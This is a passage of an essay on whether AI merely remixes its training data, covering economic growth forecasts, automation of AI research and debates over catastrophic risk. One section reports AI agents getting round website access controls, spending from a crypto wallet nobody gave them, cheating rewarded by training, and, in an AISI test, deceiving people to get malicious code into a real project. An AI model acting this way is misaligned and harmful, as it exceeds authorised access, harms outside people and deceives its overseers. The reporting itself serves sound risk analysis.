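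|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 87% | 1.25% |
| Makes existing work 5% more productive, once | 19% | 96% | 1.25% |
| Doubles research effort, once | 21% | 123% | 1.25% |
| Makes research effort grow by 8% a year | 15% | 167% | 2.5% |

Doubling research effort lifts the growth rate to about 2.1% at first, but the gain fades as ideas get harder to find. Growth stays higher only if research effort keeps growing faster. That is difficult with human researchers but much easier with AI ones, because companies can keep adding computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if research effort grew about fivefold every year for a decade, technology would reach around 50 times its starting level, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. The result is very uncertain because it comes from applying an equation that describes a world where research effort grew by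 4% a year to growth a hundred times as fast.

The equation doesn't require ideas to be original in any deep sense. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman treated every new idea as a combination of old ones. A thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs, and he argued that the limit on growth is people's capacity to work through the possibilities. AI could add to that capacity, so someone who believes AI only remixes its training data could still expect it to speed up growth.

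### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. His calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) goes roughly like this:

1. About 20% of the work in the American economy is exposed to AI, according to the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*.
2. Businesses will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work.
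3. Experiments suggest that AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of such tasks. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total falls by about 14.4%.
4. Productivity therefore rises by $0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$, or 0.66%, over the ten years.

That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowers the total to about 0.53%, because the experiments covered easy tasks and many of the remaining tasks have no clear measure of success for an AI to learn from (the verifier problem).

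The method can't produce a large number. Even if businesses used AI for all of the exposed work, the gain would be only 2.9%.

Acemoglu excludes new science because its benefits may not arrive within ten years, so his estimate doesn't depend on the claim that AI only remixes its training data. But anyone who quotes 0.66% as the whole economic effect of AI is assuming that AI's contribution to science will be negligible. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that if many of the gains come in years 10 to 15, Acemoglu's paper is misleading even though its wording is defensible. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that the total also omits any gains or losses from new kinds of tasks.

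Estimates of the gains from existing tasks vary widely even without that question. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Aghion and Bunel, who put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, up to about 19 times Acemoglu's figure. Aghion and Bunel disagree with him about how many tasks businesses will automate and how soon. They also say the gains will probably be temporary unless AI automates the production of ideas.

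### Growth models with automated research

Some economists include automated research in their models and still expect slow growth. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Their main idea is that tasks can be "weak links". If every task is necessary and none can easily replace another, the slowest tasks limit overall growth.

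A simple version shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one can stand in for another, is one half. If a task accounts for a share $s$ of costs and becomes infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

A share of 2% gives a gain of about 2%. Balsinde (2026), summarising a talk on the model, reports the same figure for infinitely productive software.

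Automation has mattered so much because it kept spreading to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had not changed after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Their simulations of the future are still cautious. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites results in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly on the view that AI will automate the remaining tasks much sooner.

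Charles Jones expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth for a decade or two (Conversable Economist, 2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

That example suggests the most exact economic form of the remix claim, in which having ideas is a weak link in research that AI can never strengthen. Even this form allows for large effects. If having ideas takes up 10% of research effort and AI does the other 90% almost instantly, the same researchers can work ten times as fast. In the idea production function above, growth would jump from 1.25% to about 7% before slowly falling back, and productivity after ten years would be 57% higher instead of 13%. If having ideas takes up half of research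 effort, the speed only doubles, as in the third row of the table. So a growth forecast depends heavily on the share of research effort spent having ideas, which the remix claim does not specify.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two conditions for AI research to keep accelerating. First, each doubling of effort has to more than double the supply of AI researchers, through improvements that let the same computers run more of them. Second, AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that people don't become the limiting factor. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth could likewise explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

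Growth could accelerate even if AI never has a new idea. *GATE* (2025) is a model that holds the level of technology in the economy constant, so AI affects output only by doing people's work. Once AI can do every job, an economy can build more workers the way it builds more machines. Suppose $100 of machines and AI workers produces $30 a year, their owners reinvest half of that, and $5 worth wears out. The stock then grows by 10% a year, and output grows with it. A sceptic can reject GATE because it assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all human jobs, but would then need an argument that AI can't do ordinary work, which the remix claim doesn't supply.

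### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues tested how much forecasts of American economic growth depend on AI's abilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public to predict growth. They also asked for predictions for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and models write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

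These are the median forecasts of annual growth for 2045–2049:

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

To answer the question about rapid progress, the economists had to set aside most doubts about what AI can do, including most versions of the remix claim. Even then, the median economist raised the growth forecast by just one percentage point. That would make the economy about 27% larger after 25 years than it would otherwise be, which is far short of explosive growth. Their reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure. They also gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance, so doubts about AI's abilities had some effect on their overall forecasts.

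A statistical breakdown of the forecasts supports the same conclusion. Experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress.

Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, so the sample may not be representative. The survey also ended before the mathematical discoveries of 2026. Those discoveries may have made the rapid scenario seem more likely to economists, but they don't speed up adoption or the construction of power stations.

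### How much of its own research OpenAI has automated

AI companies have the best data on how much research AI can do, because they use their own models to develop new ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

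*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises newer figures that OpenAI published in November. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase doesn't measure improvement in the models alone.

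Most of these figures concern carrying out research, but the remix claim is about having the ideas. According to OpenAI's September report, people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what agents write. That low fraction is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a decision about what to try next may take one sentence and the code to try it thousands of lines. Planning would look small in a count of tokens even if agents did all of it. Epoch AI's experiment, in which models failed to come up with a recent training method or anything as good, is better evidence about ideas.

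OpenAI also applies the weak-link argument to itself, noting that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the company's data to argue that popular forecasts are far too optimistic. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, one set of benchmark-based forecasts gives task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's agents can handle in real work. He had already argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His case rests on diminishing returns and the rising cost of progress, so it would be just as strong even if AI had brilliant ideas.

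Outsiders know less about Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were speeding up AI progress. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the published report.

The figures are also relevant to investors' returns. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days at that rate. OpenAI doesn't pay itself list prices, so this isn't a measure of revenue. But when asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents. Researchers evidently find AI extremely useful while still choosing the ideas themselves, so premise 4, that repaying investors requires origination, looks doubtful.

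### Investors and founders who use the claim

Julien Garran of the MacroStrategy Partnership, a research firm that advises 220 institutional investors, made a claim close to the remix claim in a 2025 note. Goldstein reported in *The AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com frenzy* that Garran argued nobody can build a commercially valuable app with a language model. Garran said the output is generic, subject to copyright or "regurgitated public domain", such as homework. He advised clients to hold less than the usual share of AI and platform companies.

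Being generic is weak evidence that a product won't sell. A business that buys payroll software wants it to do what all payroll software does, and homework help is in great demand even though the answers are old.

Garran's most striking figure, that the bubble was 17 times the size of the dot-com bubble, doesn't depend on whether AI can be original. He calculated it by estimating how much investment had been wasted because interest rates were too low, and he included housing, offices and digital collectibles. His other arguments could also be true even if AI regularly made original discoveries: each generation of models costs about ten times as much to train, competitors catch up quickly, and the heaviest users cost more to serve than they pay.

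He also thought that language models had reached their limits. His test was whether a new model cost ten times as much without being much better, and he believed GPT-5 had already met that condition. The models that settled famous mathematical problems in 2026 are strong evidence that he was wrong.

Many other investors fear a bubble without mentioning originality. GMO (2026), an investment firm, compared the market with those of 1929 and 2000, when investors paid record prices for record earnings and assumed that both would last. Fund managers surveyed by Bank of America named a bubble in AI shares as the biggest risk to markets, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Fortune also lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who concede that "something bubbly is going on". OpenAI plans to build an automated researcher, so Altman can hardly believe that AI is unable to originate anything.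 We therefore can't assume that people who expect a crash believe the remix claim.

Some founders have staked companies on the limits of language models. LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, which works on "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. The Decoder reports that a growing number of researchers see language models as a dead end and want new architectures. LeCun's objection is more that language models don't understand the physical world than that they remix their training data, and he now has a financial interest in being right. His investors needn't agree with him. A fund that gives AMI Labs a 10% chance of returning 20 times its money expects to double it on average, even if it thinks language models will probably succeed.

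The same caution applies to companies that promise discovery. In January, OpenAI (2026) quoted Kevin Weil, who runs its science division, as saying that science was "entering a new acceleration phase". Weil had deleted his post about ten Erdős problems three months earlier. The company's model did solve a famous Erdős problem in May, but neither his mistake nor that success is much evidence about science as a whole. OpenAI also sells the product he was describing.

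### The fall in AI shares

On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, about returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). Doubt that AI can originate anything was not among these worries, though we might expect it to show up in a sell-off like this if investors held it.

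Worries about returns could include doubts about originality, and prices alone can't show whether they did. In a standard formula, a share that pays a dividend $D$ next year is worth

$$P = \frac{D}{r - g},$$

where $r$ is the return that investors require and $g$ is the rate at which they expect the dividend to grow. If $r$ is 8% and $g$ is 5%, the share is worth about 33 times its dividend. If investors decide that AI will discover less and lower $g$ to 4%, the price falls by a quarter, to 25 times the dividend. It falls by exactly the same amount if financing gets more expensive and $r$ rises to 9%.

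A better test would use events that change people's views about originality and little else, such as the announcements of AI's mathematical proofs. If doubts about originality were holding down AI shares, those shares should have outperformed the rest of the market within a day or two of each announcement. The monthly figures offer little support for this theory. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, and chip companies' shares fell by more than 10% that month, according to 24/7 Wall St. But other news could easily have outweighed the proof, and rumours in the months before may have led some investors to expect it.

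Researchers could also compare companies. Doubts about AI's originality should hurt a firm that uses AI to discover drugs much more than one that sells automated customer service, while higher borrowing costs would hurt any firm with large debts. The most direct method is to ask fund managers whether they think AI can make original discoveries, then see whether those who say no hold fewer AI shares and whether those who say yes sell if they later come to doubt it.

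## Does the belief make people complacent about catastrophic risk?

The University of Bath (2024) announced that large language models "pose no existential threat to humanity" because they can't learn independently or acquire new skills. An existential threat is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The belief that AI can't originate anything might make people complacent about catastrophe, but only if they reason this way and the reasoning is flawed. If the reasoning is sound, they are right to worry less.

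### From no new skills to no danger

Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, gives policymakers the most careful version of the argument. He was one of the researchers behind the Bath announcement. Other researchers had reported that language models developed abilities nobody had trained them for as they grew, which led to fears that a future model might suddenly learn to plan against people. His team explained these abilities by in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, together with memory and skill with language. The argument then goes roughly like this:

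1. A language model handles a new task by following instructions or examples, not by reasoning for itself.
2. So it can't develop skills or plans that nobody asked for.
3. A model would need such skills and plans to threaten humanity.
4. So language models are not an existential threat.

This claim concerns skills and independence rather than ideas, so it differs slightly from the remix claim. An article in The Wire Science comes closer, describing today's models as programs that "mimic human creativity" by predicting the next word, sound or pixel. It says there is no obvious path from them to an AI that could form a hostile intent or escape all control.

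Tayyar Madabushi's version of the argument is stronger than most because it claims less. He thinks fake news written with language models is a grave threat to democracy, and he allows that a completely different technology might one day be dangerous. But the first step of his argument looks much weaker than when he wrote, because there was no worked solution to the unit distance problem that OpenAI's model could have been shown.

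The argument would have a gap even if its first step were true. The Bath announcement concludes that language models are "inherently controllable, predictable and safe", but a system that only follows instructions is unsafe if a criminal writes them or if they leave out something important. We have to look at particular dangers to find out how much danger remains if models lack originality.

### Misuse of known methods

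In May 2017, the WannaCry attack locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Locking people's files and demanding a ransom was already a common crime. The attack did so much damage because many organisations hadn't installed the fix, not because the method was original.

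AI can make known methods more dangerous by supplying labour and skill. A fraudster who could write to 50 people a day can use a model to write to 50,000, in any language, and answer every reply. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24, the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for the years to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. People did great harm in all three ways long before AI, so none of these dangers requires a model to have a new idea.

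Originality would still make misuse worse, because defenders prepare for the attacks they know about. The known methods that could kill millions of people also require materials, equipment and organisation, and a chatbot's advice can't replace all of those. So someone who doubts AI's originality can reasonably worry less about entirely new weapons, but those are only one part of the danger from misuse.

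### Finding flaws in software

A newly discovered software flaw is usually a new example of an old mistake. The Heartbleed flaw, which researchers disclosed in 2014, let anyone ask a web server to repeat a short message while claiming that the message was much longer. The server didn't check the length, so it sent back whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords. Programmers had known about this kind of mistake for decades, yet this one went unnoticed for about two years in software that much of the web relied on.

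In Boden's terms, finding such flaws takes exploratory creativity at most. A model can also try many possibilities easily, because it can often verify each one reliably by checking whether the program crashes or leaks data. FunSearch did well under these conditions.

Attackers also have an advantage of numbers. Suppose a large system has 1,000 flaws and its defenders find and fix 95% of them, leaving 50. If an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each remaining flaw, the chance of finding at least one is

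$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

Defenders can use the same models and can start earlier because they have the code first. Anthropic offers its Mythos 5 model only by invitation, through a programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends mostly on how fast people can fix the vulnerabilities the models find.

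### AI that speeds up AI research

Faster research could be dangerous because companies might build much more capable systems before anyone knows how to test or control the previous ones. AI agents already carry out a growing share of research tasks at OpenAI, but people still choose most of the ideas.

Originality matters most for the danger that AI will speed up AI research. As with growth forecasts, a lot depends on how much research effort goes into having ideas. If having ideas takes a fifth of the effort and AI does the rest almost instantly, five years of progress could take one. That would leave governments very little time to respond, though it falls well short of a runaway process in which each improvement speeds up the next without limit. If the remix claim were true and AI could never have research ideas, a runaway process would be much less likely, but a fivefold acceleration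 would still be possible.

### Agents that act against instructions

OpenAI has published a list of cases in which its AI agents did things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the list had reached 19 cases by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. In one, a government website blocked an agent that was trying to get data for a research task. The agent found a way round the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, after repeatedly asking in its chain of thought whether this was ethical.

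In another case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and spent money from the wallet to finish its task. The model had questioned whether it had permission, but decided the funds were "effectively abandoned".

Neither case appears to involve an original idea. People have long got round website restrictions and made excuses for taking other people's money. The agents were also pursuing tasks that people had given them, so they didn't need the independent goals or hostile intent that AI lacks, according to Tayyar Madabushi and The Wire Science.

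Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has suggested a simple explanation for another incident, in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini quotes him as saying there is reason to believe OpenAI's training rewarded successful cheating. If a scoring program doesn't detect that a model has cheated, it gives the model a good score, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to cheat again. A model can learn to cheat this way without inventing anything, as long as it occasionally tries a forbidden shortcut and goes undetected. In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect.

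A more serious incident happened in July 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge with their safety filters switched off. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived people to get the code approved.

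In 2024, an engineer discovered malicious code in XZ Utils, a compression tool used by many Linux systems. Someone had hidden it there after spending about two years winning the maintainer's trust. A model could have learned this technique from any of the many articles about the case.

The AISI incident ended well. Security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the testing systems on 28 July, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The developer refused the malicious code, and iTnews reports that the institute has found no resulting harm. The institute notes that the public doesn't normally get these models without safety filters. OpenAI's record is less reassuring because it took two or three months to discover three of the four incidents it disclosed in October.

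None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe. They are strong evidence that language models aren't "inherently controllable", but weak evidence about whether an agent could cause enormous harm while people were determined to stop it. Agents that cause trouble today need only one thing that somebody forgot to secure, but an agent that had to defeat every defence people could devise would probably need new ideas.

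### "It is already on the internet"

A common reply to worries about misuse is that anything dangerous a chatbot could explain is already on the internet. This is an argument about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If $N_0$ people would attempt some attack without the model and each has a chance $p_0$ of succeeding, and the model changes these numbers to $N_1$ and $p_1$, then the expected number of additional successes is

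$$N_1 p_1 - N_0 p_0.$$

The argument has been especially important in the debate over open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't withdraw them later, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safety training. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that critics of open release should compare a model with existing tools, such as search engines, and take existing defences into account. It found that most studies of misuse hadn't done this. The US Commerce Department took a similar approach in a report the same year and recommended monitoring open-weight models for marginal risk instead of restricting them.

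The principle is sound, since banning a model that adds nothing to a danger would do no good and would deprive people of its benefits. But "it is already on the internet" is often a poor estimate of marginal risk, because people also have to find the information, understand it, notice their mistakes and keep going. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and a person has a 50% chance of managing each. The chance of managing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of managing all five rises to about 8%. Modest help at every step therefore makes success about two and a half times as likely, and more people may also try.

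Studies of how much models help people with biology have had mixed results. In early 2024, OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students questions about creating biological threats. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy than those without it, and the students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

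In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) tested expert virologists and AI models on practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to find online. The virologists, who had internet access, averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. This result suggests that a model can offer more than a search engine does. However, a model that answers questions well may not help people do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks, with or without help from language models. Those with help were not significantly more likely to complete the series, though they did slightly better on most individual tasks.

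In mid-2025, models probably gave beginners only modest practical help, but may have given experts more. These results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Estimates of marginal risk soon go out of date because both models and defences change.

Its baseline can also shift misleadingly. If each new model makes an attack only 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, every release looks harmless, but after ten releases the attack is $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times as likely to succeed. A fair assessment would compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before language models existed.

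The remix claim makes the marginal risk argument sound more convincing than it is, though the argument doesn't depend on it. If models could only copy public text, they would add little except convenience. A model that can recombine ideas may add much more, even if every idea is public. Google's AI co-scientist gave José Penadés a useful answer by combining findings that other people could have read. Combining scattered facts might also help someone trying to cause harm.

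### Experts who see a tool and experts who see an agent

Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The survey didn't show how much of the disagreement came from doubts about what AI can do.

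Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated the beliefs behind such estimates. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. Most were academics, and about a tenth worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are six of the results:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
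|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
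| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that we could simply turn it off and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned.

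None of the nine statements is about originality, but the one about existing methods is close. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, which would presumably require original ideas. Only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AGI, while 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So at least half of the experts didn't agree that existing methods could produce AGI but still thought researchers should be concerned. Some of them may have expected new methods or had misuse in mind.

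One expert did make something like the inference from remixing to low risk. Asked about the top misconception about catastrophic risk, the expert wrote that language models lack "the reasoning abilities required to synthesise new knowledge" and have no motivations or objectives. Even this argument depends largely on the lack of objectives, and a very original system could still lack them.

Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, since people worried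 about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

### Does changing what people believe about AI change their worry?

No published experiment seems to have changed people's beliefs about AI's originality and then measured how much they worried about catastrophe. The closest studies changed other beliefs about AI.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues told 254 American adults about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. Half read that Corion couldn't act independently or even turn itself on. The others read that it did both, and that it had once decided to stop doing calculations and read about wind and heat instead. A system that chooses its own subject would meet one of Runco's conditions for real creativity.

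People who read about the independent Corion thought AI in general was more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This is a small effect of 0.28 standard deviations, meaning the average person in this group was more worried than about 61% of the other group. The story changed their beliefs about Corion's independence much more, by 3.2 standard deviations. The story had no clear effect on support for banning advanced AI.

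Other experiments have also found small effects, or effects on worry but not on support for policies. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 Americans and told some of them that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060 (*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, UC Merced, 2025). Shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but left their support for retraining or a universal basic income essentially unchanged. However, only the 2060 forecast raised worry by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because people found it more believable.

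In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people articles with or without humanlike wording, which is similar to testing whether calling AI a "parrot" reassures them. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to people's views on losing control of AI, safety testing or AI's effect on society. But both versions described the same abilities, so the experiment didn't test the effect of believing that AI can do less.

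In the same study, 97 people became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing after reading articles that warned of catastrophic dangers from AI. The results on loss of control were inconclusive. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. The audience's median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard the speaker's case. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Short readings about AI risk also barely changed experts' views in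 Field's survey.

These experiments give some reason to expect that persuading people AI can originate ideas would make them slightly more worried. They give little reason to expect a large change in the policies people support. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving one group an accurate account of the unit distance proof and another an accurate account of the ten Erdős "solutions" that GPT-5 had found in old papers. They would then ask both groups whether AI can originate ideas, how likely various catastrophes are, and which policies they support. If the groups differed on whether AI can originate ideas but not on how dangerous it is, the belief probably wouldn't be making people complacent.

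### Worried people who misunderstand chatbots

Opinion polls are evidence against the idea that people who underestimate AI are relaxed about it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February. Of those surveyed, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. About two thirds thought AI was advancing too fast.

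Thinking of a chatbot as a database doesn't seem to make people see AI as harmless. In the Searchlight survey, two thirds of Americans chose explanations that imply a chatbot's answers exist before anyone asks for them. If both surveys describe the same public, at least about a third of Americans hold that mistaken view and also think AI is moving too fast.

Many of the negative answers in the Pew survey could reflect worry about privacy rather than catastrophe, since about seven in ten people expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 48% of American adults agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, so many people take the idea seriously, at least when a pollster asks. But it doesn't seem to affect them much. When Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, existential risk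 was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. Their suggested explanations, that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth, don't involve the remix claim.

Support for regulation may not depend on fear of catastrophe either. The consultancy Engagious reports in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) that people backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic future risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. So even if doubts about AI's originality made people less worried, they might still support many of the measures that would reduce the danger.

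It also matters how much worry is justified. Risk complacency means giving a danger less attention or preparation than the evidence warrants, so someone can worry less without being complacent. Suppose a person thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance if AI can originate ideas and a 1% chance if it can't, and is 80% sure that it can't. That person should put the overall chance at

$$0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 1.8\%.$$

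The belief has reasonably reduced the estimate of catastrophic risk by nearly two thirds. Someone with the same beliefs who treats the risk as zero is complacent, because they forget that some dangers don't require originality and that they could be wrong about AI only remixing its training data.

### The case against talking about catastrophe

Some critics think people pay too much attention to catastrophic risk. Emily Bender, who co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American in 2023 that AI already causes harm through wrongful arrests, surveillance and fake pornography. They think talk of the end of humanity distracts from these harms and makes companies' products seem more powerful than they are. They develop the argument in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature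 called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive". GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?* quotes Tayyar Madabushi as saying that the story of AI as a threat "diverts attention from the genuine issues".

Bender and Hanna doubt that language models understand anything, which is one reason they dismiss stories about superintelligence. But their case for working on present harms doesn't depend on that doubt, since a wrongful arrest is just as bad whether or not AI can prove theorems. Their point about companies' motives doesn't depend on it either, though a company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. OpenAI's list of misbehaving agents is unflattering to the company, and AISI doesn't sell AI models.

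The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world because factories and institutions adapted slowly. They expect people to keep control of AI and think society should prepare for many kinds of failure instead of trying to prevent one imagined disaster. They also argue that developers can't prevent misuse by making models safe, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put many defences elsewhere, such as in email filters.

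Almost none of this depends on the remix claim. AI could make brilliant discoveries and still spread slowly through hospitals and government offices. The AISI incident gives their approach some support because ordinary defences worked. Monitoring detected the data leaving the system, and a developer refused suspicious code. But slow adoption offers little protection against accidents inside AI companies, and several of the incidents OpenAI disclosed happened during testing, before customers had the model.

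Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants saw five headlines about existential risks from AI, others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, or how likely and how serious such outcomes were.

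Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less concerned about present harms. In the largest experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whatever headlines they had seen.

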